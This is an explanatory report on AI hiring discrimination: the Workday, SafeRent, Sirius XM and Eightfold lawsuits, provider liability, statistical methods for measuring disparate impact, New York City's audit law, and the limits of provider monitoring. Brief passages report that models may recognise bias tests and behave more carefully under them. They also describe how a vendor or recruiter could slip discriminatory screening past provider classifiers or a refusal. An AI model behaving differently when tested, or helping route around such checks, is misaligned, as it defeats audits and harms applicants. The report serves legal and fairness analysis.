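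In the same decision, Lin let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. Workday called the allegations false and says that its tools look only at job qualifications and that it tests them to confirm they do not harm protected groups. Looking only at qualifications does little to resolve the claim about career gaps, because a gap can reflect both experience and illness.

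### The dispute over suing as a group

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. The plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its AI on its customers' existing employees, so it learns to prefer similar applicants. Workday disputes this. To show the system's scale, the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who gave figures of more than 356 million applications in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every thirteen applications, so most applications would have failed even under a fair system.

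Workday responded on 10 November with one filing opposing the class action and another asking Lin to decertify the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers did not immediately comment on the filings to Reuters, so this account of their argument relies mainly on the September motion and the positions Lin accepted in 2025.

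Workday first argues that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says a court would have to judge job by job whether it acted as an agent, because recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. The plaintiffs argue that Workday can be liable without making the final decision, because its recommendations shaped who got through. In 2025 Lin agreed that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically. But if recruiters at an employer never looked at the ratings, a "low" rating there harmed nobody. Neither side's general description of the software shows how often recruiters followed the ratings.

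Workday also denies that the plaintiffs are challenging a single system. They challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Two companies built them on different data, and each customer turns them on and configures them. The plaintiffs won the preliminary ruling by describing all of Workday's AI recommendations as a single policy, under which differences between employers did not matter. That description was easier to defend before the evidence came in. It fits Fetch especially badly, because a person Fetch fails to find may never learn about the job. Lin could also certify a narrower group for each feature.

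Membership in the collective depends on having been scored by Workday's AI, and the company's most damaging argument is that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 "there is no evidence" that the AI ever assessed them. Of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on one of the three features and nearly 500 had not. The applicants can fairly reply that they had no way to know which employers used which features, and that the records are on Workday's servers. In 2025 the company confirmed that it could see which customers had enabled AI and, with a customer's consent, retrieve an applicant's rating.

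Workday draws a further, much weaker conclusion from those declarations. It points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer used the features. But people joined this case because employers had rejected them, so their experiences with both kinds of employer would look alike even if the software made rejection twice as likely.

The last gap is in the data. Workday says that the records the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. An age claim needs evidence that older applicants did worse, and a motion on behalf of 15,000 people is weak without it. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order.

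Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins both, the members of the collective would have to sue one by one, according to Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Mobley's own claims would continue. The plaintiffs also have to show that their lawyers can handle a case of this size. Lin questioned that in January 2026, after they asked for a six-month extension one week before their class motion was due. If the plaintiffs win both motions, that would establish only that they may sue together.

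### Three other lawsuits

*Louis v. SafeRent* got further than Mobley's case has. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, used a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. A management company refused her a flat because of a low score from SafeRent, which sells tenant-screening reports. She and another Black renter sued both companies in 2022. They argued that SafeRent based the score on credit history and left out the voucher, which put Black and Hispanic renters at a disadvantage. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the judge let the main claims against it proceed. In 2024 the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless an independent organisation had validated the score.

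The plaintiffs in that case did not need Mobley's agent theory. The Fair Housing Act forbids making a home unavailable because of race, and its main prohibition is not limited to particular kinds of organisation. Title VII's hiring rules apply chiefly to employers, employment agencies and unions. A vendor may therefore be easier to sue over a score used to reject tenants than over one used to reject job applicants.

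In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, the defendant is the employer. Arshon Harper, a Black IT worker, sued the radio company in 2025 after about 150 applications led to one interview. He claims that AI in the company's recruitment software, supplied by iCIMS, used details such as schools and postcodes as proxies for race.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, concerns software Eightfold sells to profile and score job applicants. The plaintiffs do not allege discrimination. They argue that the scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law on credit files and background checks. Mills contrasts this theory with Mobley's in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026). If the theory succeeds, an employer that uses such a score will have to get the applicant's permission, provide a copy before rejecting them because of it, and give them time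 to respond. The applicant could then dispute errors with the vendor. None of this requires statistics about older or Black applicants, and applicants who would otherwise have only a rejection email would get a copy of their score.

| Case | Who was sued | Theory | How far it has gone | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Vendor | Disparate impact, with the vendor as the employers' agent; California law | Claims allowed to proceed; group hearing on 9 March 2027 | Unclear; the court describes AI that extracts and matches skills |
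| *Louis v. SafeRent* | Vendor and management company | Disparate impact under housing law; state law | Settled in 2024 without admission | No; a score based on credit and rental records |
| *Harper v. Sirius XM* | Employer | Disparate treatment and impact by race | Filed in 2025; no known finding of discrimination | Unclear |
| *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* | Vendor | Undisclosed consumer reports | Filed in 2026; no known ruling that the scores are consumer reports | Reportedly part of the system |

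### Could liability reach the model provider?

None of these four cases is against a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI for supplying a general-purpose model to a vendor. No court appears to have ruled on whether discrimination law makes such a provider liable for what the vendor's product does.

Lin's reasoning can support either answer. If the test is who exercises judgement, the provider is deeply involved, because the model produces the hospital screener's score and the vendor's code mostly passes it on. In 2025 Workday told the court that one of its features was only a bridge to other companies' AI. If a court accepted that argument from a vendor, the applicants' lawyers would naturally look at whoever supplied the AI.

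An agent normally acts on someone's behalf and under their control, and both consent to the arrangement. The hospital delegated screening to the vendor, but the hospital may not know which model the product uses, and the model's provider may not know that the hospital exists. A claimant could argue that the vendor appointed the provider as a sub-agent, but renting out a model that thousands of companies use for many purposes looks more like selling a component. The agent theory probably covers only the vendor, unless the provider helped to build the hiring product. A provider that sells its own hiring product is itself the vendor. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it planned a jobs platform to match workers with employers, and such a service might also count as an employment agency.

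The Fair Housing Act's text is less of an obstacle because it doesn't require the defendant to be anyone's agent. A renter would still have to show that the provider's model, rather than the vendor's instructions or the landlord's cut-off, made the home unavailable.

Title VII doesn't prohibit aiding and abetting discrimination, but state laws in California, New York and New Jersey do. Mobley's early complaints included an aiding-and-abetting claim against Workday under California law. Such claims generally require that the defendant knew of the wrong and substantially helped with it. A provider that supplies the same model to everyone would cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that offering a widely available service did not amount to aiding the terrorists who used it. That case concerned a different statute, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. The provider's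 position would be worse if it had learned that a particular screening tool was rejecting women and kept supplying the model for it. The UK's Equality Act similarly forbids knowingly helping someone else to discriminate. Because these rules depend on knowledge, a provider that investigates its customers is easier to sue than one that doesn't.

Colorado passed a law imposing a duty of care directly on developers, but its legislature repealed the duty before it took effect. Texas's act covers only developers who intend to discriminate, and providers of general-purpose models hardly ever do. California may go furthest. In 2023 its Supreme Court held, in a case about a firm that carried out medical checks on job applicants, that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state's discrimination law. The state's 2025 regulations extend the definition of an agent to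 those who act for an employer "directly or indirectly", including through automated systems. A claimant could argue that "indirectly" covers a provider. The EU's updated product liability law covers software from 9 December 2026, but the preamble to the new directive excludes claims for discrimination alone.

There is a reasonable case for holding providers responsible. If a model marks down women's résumés because of its training, the same flaw may appear in every product built on it, and only the provider can retrain the model. But the provider knows neither the job nor the applicants, and whether a gap in scores is lawful depends on both. A duty to test the model and disclose the results would fit the provider's role better than full liability for each hiring decision.

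For now, contracts mostly determine who pays. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that Title VII gives a liable employer no right to make others who share the blame contribute. A hospital that could lose such a case therefore needs its vendor to agree to indemnify it, and the vendor needs the same promise from the provider. But providers' standard terms mostly make customers responsible for legal compliance and require them to indemnify the provider.

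Those indemnities may be unenforceable if a court finds that the provider itself discriminated. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let a housing developer recover the full cost of its disability-access violations from its architect, because a company that can pass on all of that cost has less reason to comply. A vendor could use the same argument against a provider that tried to pass on the cost of its own violation.

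## How is a disparate effect measured?

A disparate-impact claim against the hospital or its vendor starts with a count of how many people in each group applied and how many passed the screening. US agencies settled the usual method in the 1970s with written tests in mind. Those tests had a pass mark, and employers usually knew the test-takers' race and sex. A résumé screener built on a language model often lacks a pass mark, and its users may know very little about the applicants.

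### Rates, ratios and chance

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable outcome, such as an interview. Suppose the screener assesses 500 men and 500 women over a year, and advances 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 14%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{0.14}{0.20} = 0.70$$

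The four-fifths rule compares a group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. The rule comes from the federal guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC includes in its regulations (EEOC, 2024). Agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a disparate effect that the employer has to justify. Auditors and researchers use the ratio too, and would probably keep using it if the EEOC withdrew the guidelines.

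The ratio alone takes no account of luck. The standard check is the two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap between two rates with the gaps that chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

$s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the selection rate for everyone together, 17% in this example. The denominator is the standard error, roughly the gap to expect from chance. If the screener treated both groups alike, $z$ would fall above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in twenty, and statisticians conventionally call such a result significant.

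| | 500 in each group | 50 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 100 men, 70 women | 10 men, 7 women |
| Selection rates | 20% and 14% | 20% and 14% |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standard error | 2.4 points | 7.5 points |
| z | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a gap at least this large by luck | About 1% | About 42% |

The right-hand column shows the normal situation for an employer who fills one small vacancy at a time. Even if the screener advances 20% of men and 14% of women overall, a single vacancy with 50 male and 50 female applicants would show a statistically significant gap only about one time in eight. The employer would have to combine seven such vacancies for the same rates to give a z above 1.96. At one vacancy a year, that takes seven years, and the vendor will have replaced the model long before then.

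The four-fifths rule has the opposite fault in small samples. With 50 applicants in each group and a screener that gives everyone the same 17% chance, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one falls below 0.8 by chance more than half the time. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, notes that the rule doesn't account for sampling error, which makes it easy to enforce but prone to false alarms.

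The EEOC guidelines qualify the impact ratio with tests of significance. They allow that a large gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and that a smaller gap may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The practical requirement matters for a big vendor. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 20.0% and 19.8% give a z of about 3.5, which is statistically significant, but the impact ratio is 0.99 and hardly anyone would call the difference important.

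For small employers, the guidelines also let agencies consider results over a longer period, or results from the same procedure "in similar circumstances elsewhere". The second option suits software, because a hundred other hospitals may use the same screener. But the vendor holds those results. Each hospital also writes its own instructions for the screener, so a defendant could argue that the circumstances were not similar.

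### Which applications to count together

Pooling many vacancies makes the numbers more reliable, but it can also hide a gap in some of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

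The researchers then calculated the ratio for each position separately. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, Black applicants had a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The pooled figure had averaged them with positions where the gap was small or reversed. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but whose overall recommendation rates for men and women could look equal.

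Splitting the data also has a drawback, since testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance. The 10.6% figure already accounts for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged positions to 5%. Without the correction, the figure is 17.6%. The guidelines apply to selection for a particular job, so the count by position is closer to the legal question than the pooled ratio pymetrics had relied on.

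Similarly, if the screener favours men but the interviewers favour women, the final hires may look balanced. Under the guidelines, agencies should not usually examine the individual stages when the "bottom line" is balanced. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Black employees who had failed a written exam could sue over it because Black candidates failed at a higher rate, even though they ended up with more than their share of promotions. An employer therefore needs figures for the screener as well as for its hires.

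### Scores without a pass mark

Many screening tools return a score and leave the customer to set the cut-off. A selection rate can't be calculated until someone decides what counts as selected, and that decision can change the measured disparity.

Suppose the hospital's 600 applicants are half men and half women. Both groups' scores follow a bell curve, but the women's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation, a common measure of spread. If applicants scoring above the median count as selected, about 162 men and 138 women qualify, a ratio of 0.85. But the recruiter opened only the top 40 résumés, of which about 24 would come from men and 16 from women, a ratio of 0.67. A modest difference in averages therefore produces a larger disparity near the top of the list. The top-40 ratio better reflects what happened to the applicants, but it is less reliable, with a z of only 1.3.

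*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) adapts the four-fifths rule to these systems by measuring how many candidates stay on the shortlist when a tester changes their demographic details. It also extends the rule's 0.8 threshold "by analogy" to measures of ranking stability. The guidelines set that threshold only for selection rates, so meeting it on the other measures has no legal weight.

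A disparate effect is even harder to measure when the model produces free text. If the model writes a five-line summary of each résumé and a recruiter ranks the candidates, the model itself has selected nobody. An auditor must either turn the text into numbers, for instance by having people rate how favourable each summary sounds, or follow the recruiter's choices and try to work out how much the summaries influenced them.

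### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

All of these calculations require data on applicants' protected characteristics. Employers usually ask for this on a voluntary form, and many applicants leave it blank. Race was missing for about 60% of pymetrics' applicants, and Workday says the records in Mobley's case contain no ages. US lenders generally can't ask about race except on mortgage applications.

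Missing answers can leave the ratio almost undetermined. In the running example, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the ratio would be 0.58 if the screener rejected them all (70 out of 600 women advancing) and 1.42 if it advanced them all (170 out of 600). Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues made this calculation in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) for published audits of hiring tools in New York City. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios they could test would have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely. The figure was 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing answers had the same mix of groups as the rest.

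#### Guessing race from a name and an address

The usual substitute for missing data on race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain that it relies on Bayes' rule, a standard formula for combining evidence. The probability that someone belongs to racial group $k$ is:

$$\text{probability of group } k = \frac{a_k \times b_k}{\sum_{j} a_j \times b_j}$$

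Here $a_k$ is the share of people with that person's surname who belong to the group, and $b_k$ is the share of the whole group who live in that person's area. The denominator sums the same product over every group. For example, a surname's holders might be 60% white and 40% Black, and a neighbourhood might be home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black would then be (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or about 67%.

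The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates in car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics objected that guesses could not justify such large penalties. The method is used mainly in the United States because few other countries have tables of surnames by race. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that needs only lists of names typical of each group.

Some of the guesses are wrong, and even random errors matter. Suppose an auditor has two groups of 500 with true selection rates of 20% and 14%, and mislabels 20% of each group at random. The people labelled as the first group are now 80% first group and 20% second, and the reverse holds for the others:

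$$0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 14 = 18.8 \qquad\qquad 0.8 \times 14 + 0.2 \times 20 = 15.2$$

The six-point gap is measured as 3.6 points. The impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81 and z falls from 2.5 to 1.5, so a screener that failed both tests passes both. When two groups are the same size and a fraction $e$ of the people in each are assigned to the wrong group, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-2e$. Misassigning 10% of people therefore reduces the gap by a fifth.

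BISG's errors are not random, and they can also exaggerate a gap. BISG often labels Black people in affluent, mostly white neighbourhoods as white. If lenders approve these borrowers more often than other Black borrowers, mislabelling them makes the estimated approval rate for Black borrowers too low. Xin and colleagues compared estimated with self-reported race in data on North Carolina voters and car-insurance premiums, and found that the estimates overstated some gaps and understated others. High overall accuracy does not prevent this distortion. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG's error rate is about 15% among Florida voters, and cites research on small-business loans in which such errors biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

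Estimating race from surnames is particularly difficult for women who take a husband's surname. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) compared estimates with self-reported race in six southern states, using a version of the method that also uses first names. It correctly classified 65% of Asian men but only 55% of Asian women. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had taken the surname of a partner of another race, it correctly classified 11% using their current surnames and 51% using their earlier ones. An auditor who relied on such estimates to check a screener for bias against Hispanic women would put many of them in the wrong group.

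Statisticians can correct for some of this by working with the probabilities instead of assigning each person to one group. One such method, BIRDiE, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. That may be reasonable for a lender's formula that never uses the name. An auditor can't assume it for a language model that scores résumés with names on them, because the audit is meant to find out whether the name affects the score.

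Estimating race can also conflict with usage policies, because OpenAI's ban on inferring sensitive attributes has no exception for fairness tests. BISG needs only Census tables and a spreadsheet, so a vendor can avoid the conflict by estimating race without the model. But that doesn't help with a characteristic such as disability, which has no such table. A provider could remove the conflict by permitting inference for bias testing, as long as nobody uses the estimates in decisions about individuals.

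### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester assigns the protected characteristic and so does not have to guess it. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious applications. In the best-known study, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared callbacks for applicants with names such as Emily and Greg to callbacks for applicants with names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

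To test its screener, the hospital could make two copies of each of 200 old résumés, replacing the original name with a man's name on one and a woman's on the other. It would run all 400 through the product with its usual instructions and compare the results pair by pair. Because models can give different answers to nearly identical inputs, it should also run some résumés twice with two different men's names to measure how much results vary when the gender stays the same.

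Pairing makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose both copies get the same result in 180 of the 200 pairs. In the other 20, the man's copy alone advances 15 times and the woman's copy alone 5 times. Only those 20 pairs carry information about the name, and z is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

$$z = \frac{15 - 5}{\sqrt{15 + 5}} \approx 2.2$$

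If 40 of the men's copies and 30 of the women's advanced in total, the ordinary test would treat all the copies as 400 unrelated applicants and give a z of only 1.3. A paired test can therefore give an employer a usable answer for a single vacancy that has too few real applicants to test.

That answer covers only the effect of the name. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have passed a paired test, because changing the name on an application doesn't change whether the applicant has a diploma. A screener that deducts ten points for every career gap would pass too. To measure how that deduction affects men and women, the hospital needs to run the screener on its real applicants, or at least on a realistic mix of the careers that men and women have. A paired test is much better evidence of disparate treatment than of disparate impact.

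Names are also only one signal of race. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race by first name, dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced little difference between Black and white users, but dialect and plain statements often produced a difference. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference depended on the signal. The requests were for advice, not job applications, but the results give good reason to doubt that a hiring test that finds no difference by name would also find none with cover letters in African American English.

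#### How the test itself changes the result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked the models to rate one applicant, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four applicants. In the rankings, being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference they measured. A tester who always put the white-sounding name first would therefore have mistaken the effect of list order for racial bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) extends this work by testing identical qualifications in six kinds of decision request.

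Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models afterwards, in an open question, what the request had been for. When the four candidates differed only in their names, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. When the candidates' qualifications also varied, only 2% did. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully in it than in ordinary use. The researchers could not establish whether this happened, because the models rated the candidates equally whenever they were otherwise identical, even when the only difference was a hobby. It is safer for a hospital to mix the test résumés with ordinary ones.

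Even careful testers can mistake differences between applications for a racial disparity. One of the study's checks at first seemed to show a large penalty for Black applicants when the wording of the request changed, but the Black and white names had appeared on different applications. Among applications that appeared with both sets of names, the difference almost vanished. The study recommends planting an artificial disparity of known size to confirm that the test can find it, and checking in every subset that the groups received the same applications.

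A test result also applies only to the model version tested. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran the same test on 14 models and found that the measured racial bias reversed direction between older and newer ones. A vendor that changes its model or rewrites its prompt cannot rely on an earlier test.

Finally, comparing averages can miss harm to individuals. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines models that summarise résumés. Changing the name on a résumé can change how favourably the summary presents the candidate, and so the score that follows. The changes the paper documents have no consistent direction. If one Black applicant loses eight points because of a name and another gains eight, the group's average stays the same and its impact ratio may too. The first applicant may still have lost an interview as a result. Detecting this requires measuring how much scores differ between résumés that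 are identical except for the name, as well as which group scores higher.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

The third step of a US disparate-impact claim depends on finding a less discriminatory alternative, and far more alternatives exist for software than for a paper exam. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but select different people, so some have much less disparate impact than others.

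For the hospital's screener, the alternatives might include using another model, hiding names, changing the cut-off, or leaving career gaps out of the prompt. The vendor would compare each version's impact ratio and how well its scores identify good clerks.

The second comparison is harder because the hospital learns how well someone does the job only if it hires them, and it hired one applicant out of 600. Agreement with the recruiter's past choices is easier to measure, but those choices may be biased. Without a good measure of performance, neither side can easily show that two versions are equally valid.

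It is also unclear when a company should stop looking for a less discriminatory model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the company keeps training models while the expected reduction in disparate impact justifies the cost of another attempt. The federal guidelines require less. Under them, employers should investigate suitable alternatives when they study a test's validity, and those who make "a reasonable effort" are protected. Claimants seldom have the vendor's computers or data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) studies how they can establish, with limited resources and limited information about the disputed model, that a better alternative exists.

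Testing many prompts can also produce a false success. Suppose a vendor tries 20 prompts that all have a true gap of six points, each on a fresh batch of 500 men and 500 women. The best result will typically show a gap of only about a point and a half, purely by chance. The vendor should therefore test that prompt on new applicants before claiming an improvement. Even then, results from development may not last. Pymetrics aimed to remove adverse impact from every model before release, but Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in real use.

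### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has run the main trial of compulsory bias audits. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The hospital's screener looked better on this measure than it did on its shortlist. The law does not require figures for age or disability.

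The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that Local Law 144 does not require employers to take any specific action if the audit suggests a disparate impact, though other discrimination laws still apply. Auditors may not use inferred demographic data, which avoids BISG's errors but leaves gaps in the demographic data. They may pool data from several employers, even if those employers hire for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Given the pymetrics findings, pooling looks like a serious weakness, because a pooled ratio can pass even when individual positions fail.

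Searches have found few audits under New York City's rules. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reported 13 distinct audit reports from an early search. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits and about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that definition. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

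The published audits were often hard to use. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of them, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. More than half included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Some auditors used test data instead of real applications, which the law allows when real data are insufficient. At least one generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so those scores contain no information about the tool.

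In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also tested the complaints hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts audits like those the companies published and would gain from stricter enforcement.

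The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of published audits. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to research why so few people complain. All 32 companies in the review had published something, but an employer that publishes no audit and sends no notice is still unlikely to attract a complaint, because its applicants have no easy way to learn that software assessed them.

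## What can a model provider detect?

A provider might notice discrimination before any applicant complains, because every résumé that a vendor scores through the provider's own service passes through the provider's computers. But to enforce a ban on discrimination, the provider would need to know which requests concern real decisions, which groups the applicants belong to, and what happened to them afterwards. It usually has only the text of the requests and the model's answers. From these it can often catch an employer who tells the model to reject women, but rarely a screener that rejects women because of a rule about career gaps.

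### A screening run from the provider's side

When the hospital screens its 600 applicants, the provider receives about 600 separate requests, each with the same instructions and one résumé. Requests from a hundred other hospitals may arrive through the same vendor account, with nothing to show which hospital sent each one.

The software later ranks the scores on the vendor's machines, so the provider never learns that the recruiter opened only the top 40 files or whom the hospital interviewed.

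| Evidence needed to enforce a discrimination clause | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| The instructions to the model | Vendor; provider, while it keeps them |
| Each applicant's score | Vendor; provider, while it keeps them |
| The employer and the vacancy | Vendor and hospital |
| Applicants' sex, race, age or disability | Hospital, if applicants disclosed them |
| The cut-off, interviews and hires | Hospital, sometimes the vendor |
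| Whether the score predicts good work | Hospital, and only for people it hired |

A provider can detect an instruction like "Leave out anyone over 55" from a single request, but a vendor can easily hide this kind of age discrimination. The vendor could ask the model only to copy the graduation year from each résumé, then use its own code to discard the older applicants. The provider would see only ordinary requests to extract a date.

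The provider can also see "no unexplained gaps", but not its effect. To find the effect, it would have to group the requests by vacancy, guess each applicant's sex from their name, and compare the scores. It could do that while it still had the data. The result would be a difference in scores between guessed groups, and the provider still wouldn't know the cut-off or whether unbroken employment matters for the job.

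### Classifiers and refusals

Providers rely mainly on classifiers, automated systems that label text as a likely violation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its classifiers as Claude models, each prompted or trained to detect a specific type of violation while the main conversation continues. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, and says staff review some of the flagged content. Neither document mentions discrimination.

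A classifier for discriminatory instructions seems feasible, but if violations are rare, most of the requests it flags will be false alarms. Suppose one screening request in 10,000 contains such an instruction, and the classifier catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 95 real violations and about 10,000 requests that contain none. The provider could reduce the work by checking each vendor's standing instructions once, since the same text recurs in every request, but it would still have to check the recruiter's preferences, which change with each vacancy.

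*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged people who asked for help with their own résumés, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information.

The model may also refuse a discriminatory instruction, which protects the applicant immediately. But it must first recognise that the instruction is discriminatory, and a recruiter who gets a refusal can reword the request or apply the rule in a spreadsheet instead.

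### Analysing many conversations at once

Clio, a tool Anthropic described in December 2024, looks for patterns across conversations. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio then groups similar answers into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each cluster. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which a model provider can easily afford.

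Anthropic uses Clio for research and for safety. In research runs, the software drops clusters with too few users or conversations, and analysts see only the summaries. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises that these runs never analyse a specific customer's behaviour, so it can't use them to check one vendor's screener. In safety runs, Anthropic doesn't apply the minimum cluster sizes, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. They can then read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged and act against the account.

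The safety runs have caught misconduct that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but together they showed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

A disparate effect is also invisible in a single conversation. Clio found the spammers because their requests were unusually alike, but requests from a biased screener and a fair one would also look alike and land in the same cluster. The bias would be a small difference between the scores of two groups of applicants, which someone would have to decide to measure. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio covers only conversations, not what people do with the results, and cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

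A model asked directly to look for unfairness may also report it where there is none. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question put to the tool (renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026) requires the model to find a problem in every conversation, the model will find one. Asking "How did this score disadvantage the applicant?" about each of 600 résumés would produce 600 disadvantages. The question needs a "nothing notable" option, and even then the answers are the model's assessments of individual files rather than a comparison of groups.

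### Reports from users

Both companies accept reports of harmful or biased output. But the user of a résumé screener is the recruiter, who sees nothing odd in a score of 58, and the applicant doesn't see the score.

Providers may also fail to respond to reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's EU form. It published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Those reports concerned self-harm and eating disorders, where the harm was visible in the answers themselves. A complaint that a screener marks women down by three points would need far more investigation.

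### Traffic that the provider cannot examine

Providers delete much of this evidence quickly. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API (the connection through which a vendor's software uses a model) for up to 30 days. These logs may include prompts and answers. A small employer can take years to receive enough applications to reveal a gap. A large vendor's traffic could supply enough data within a day, but someone would have to analyse it before the provider deleted it.

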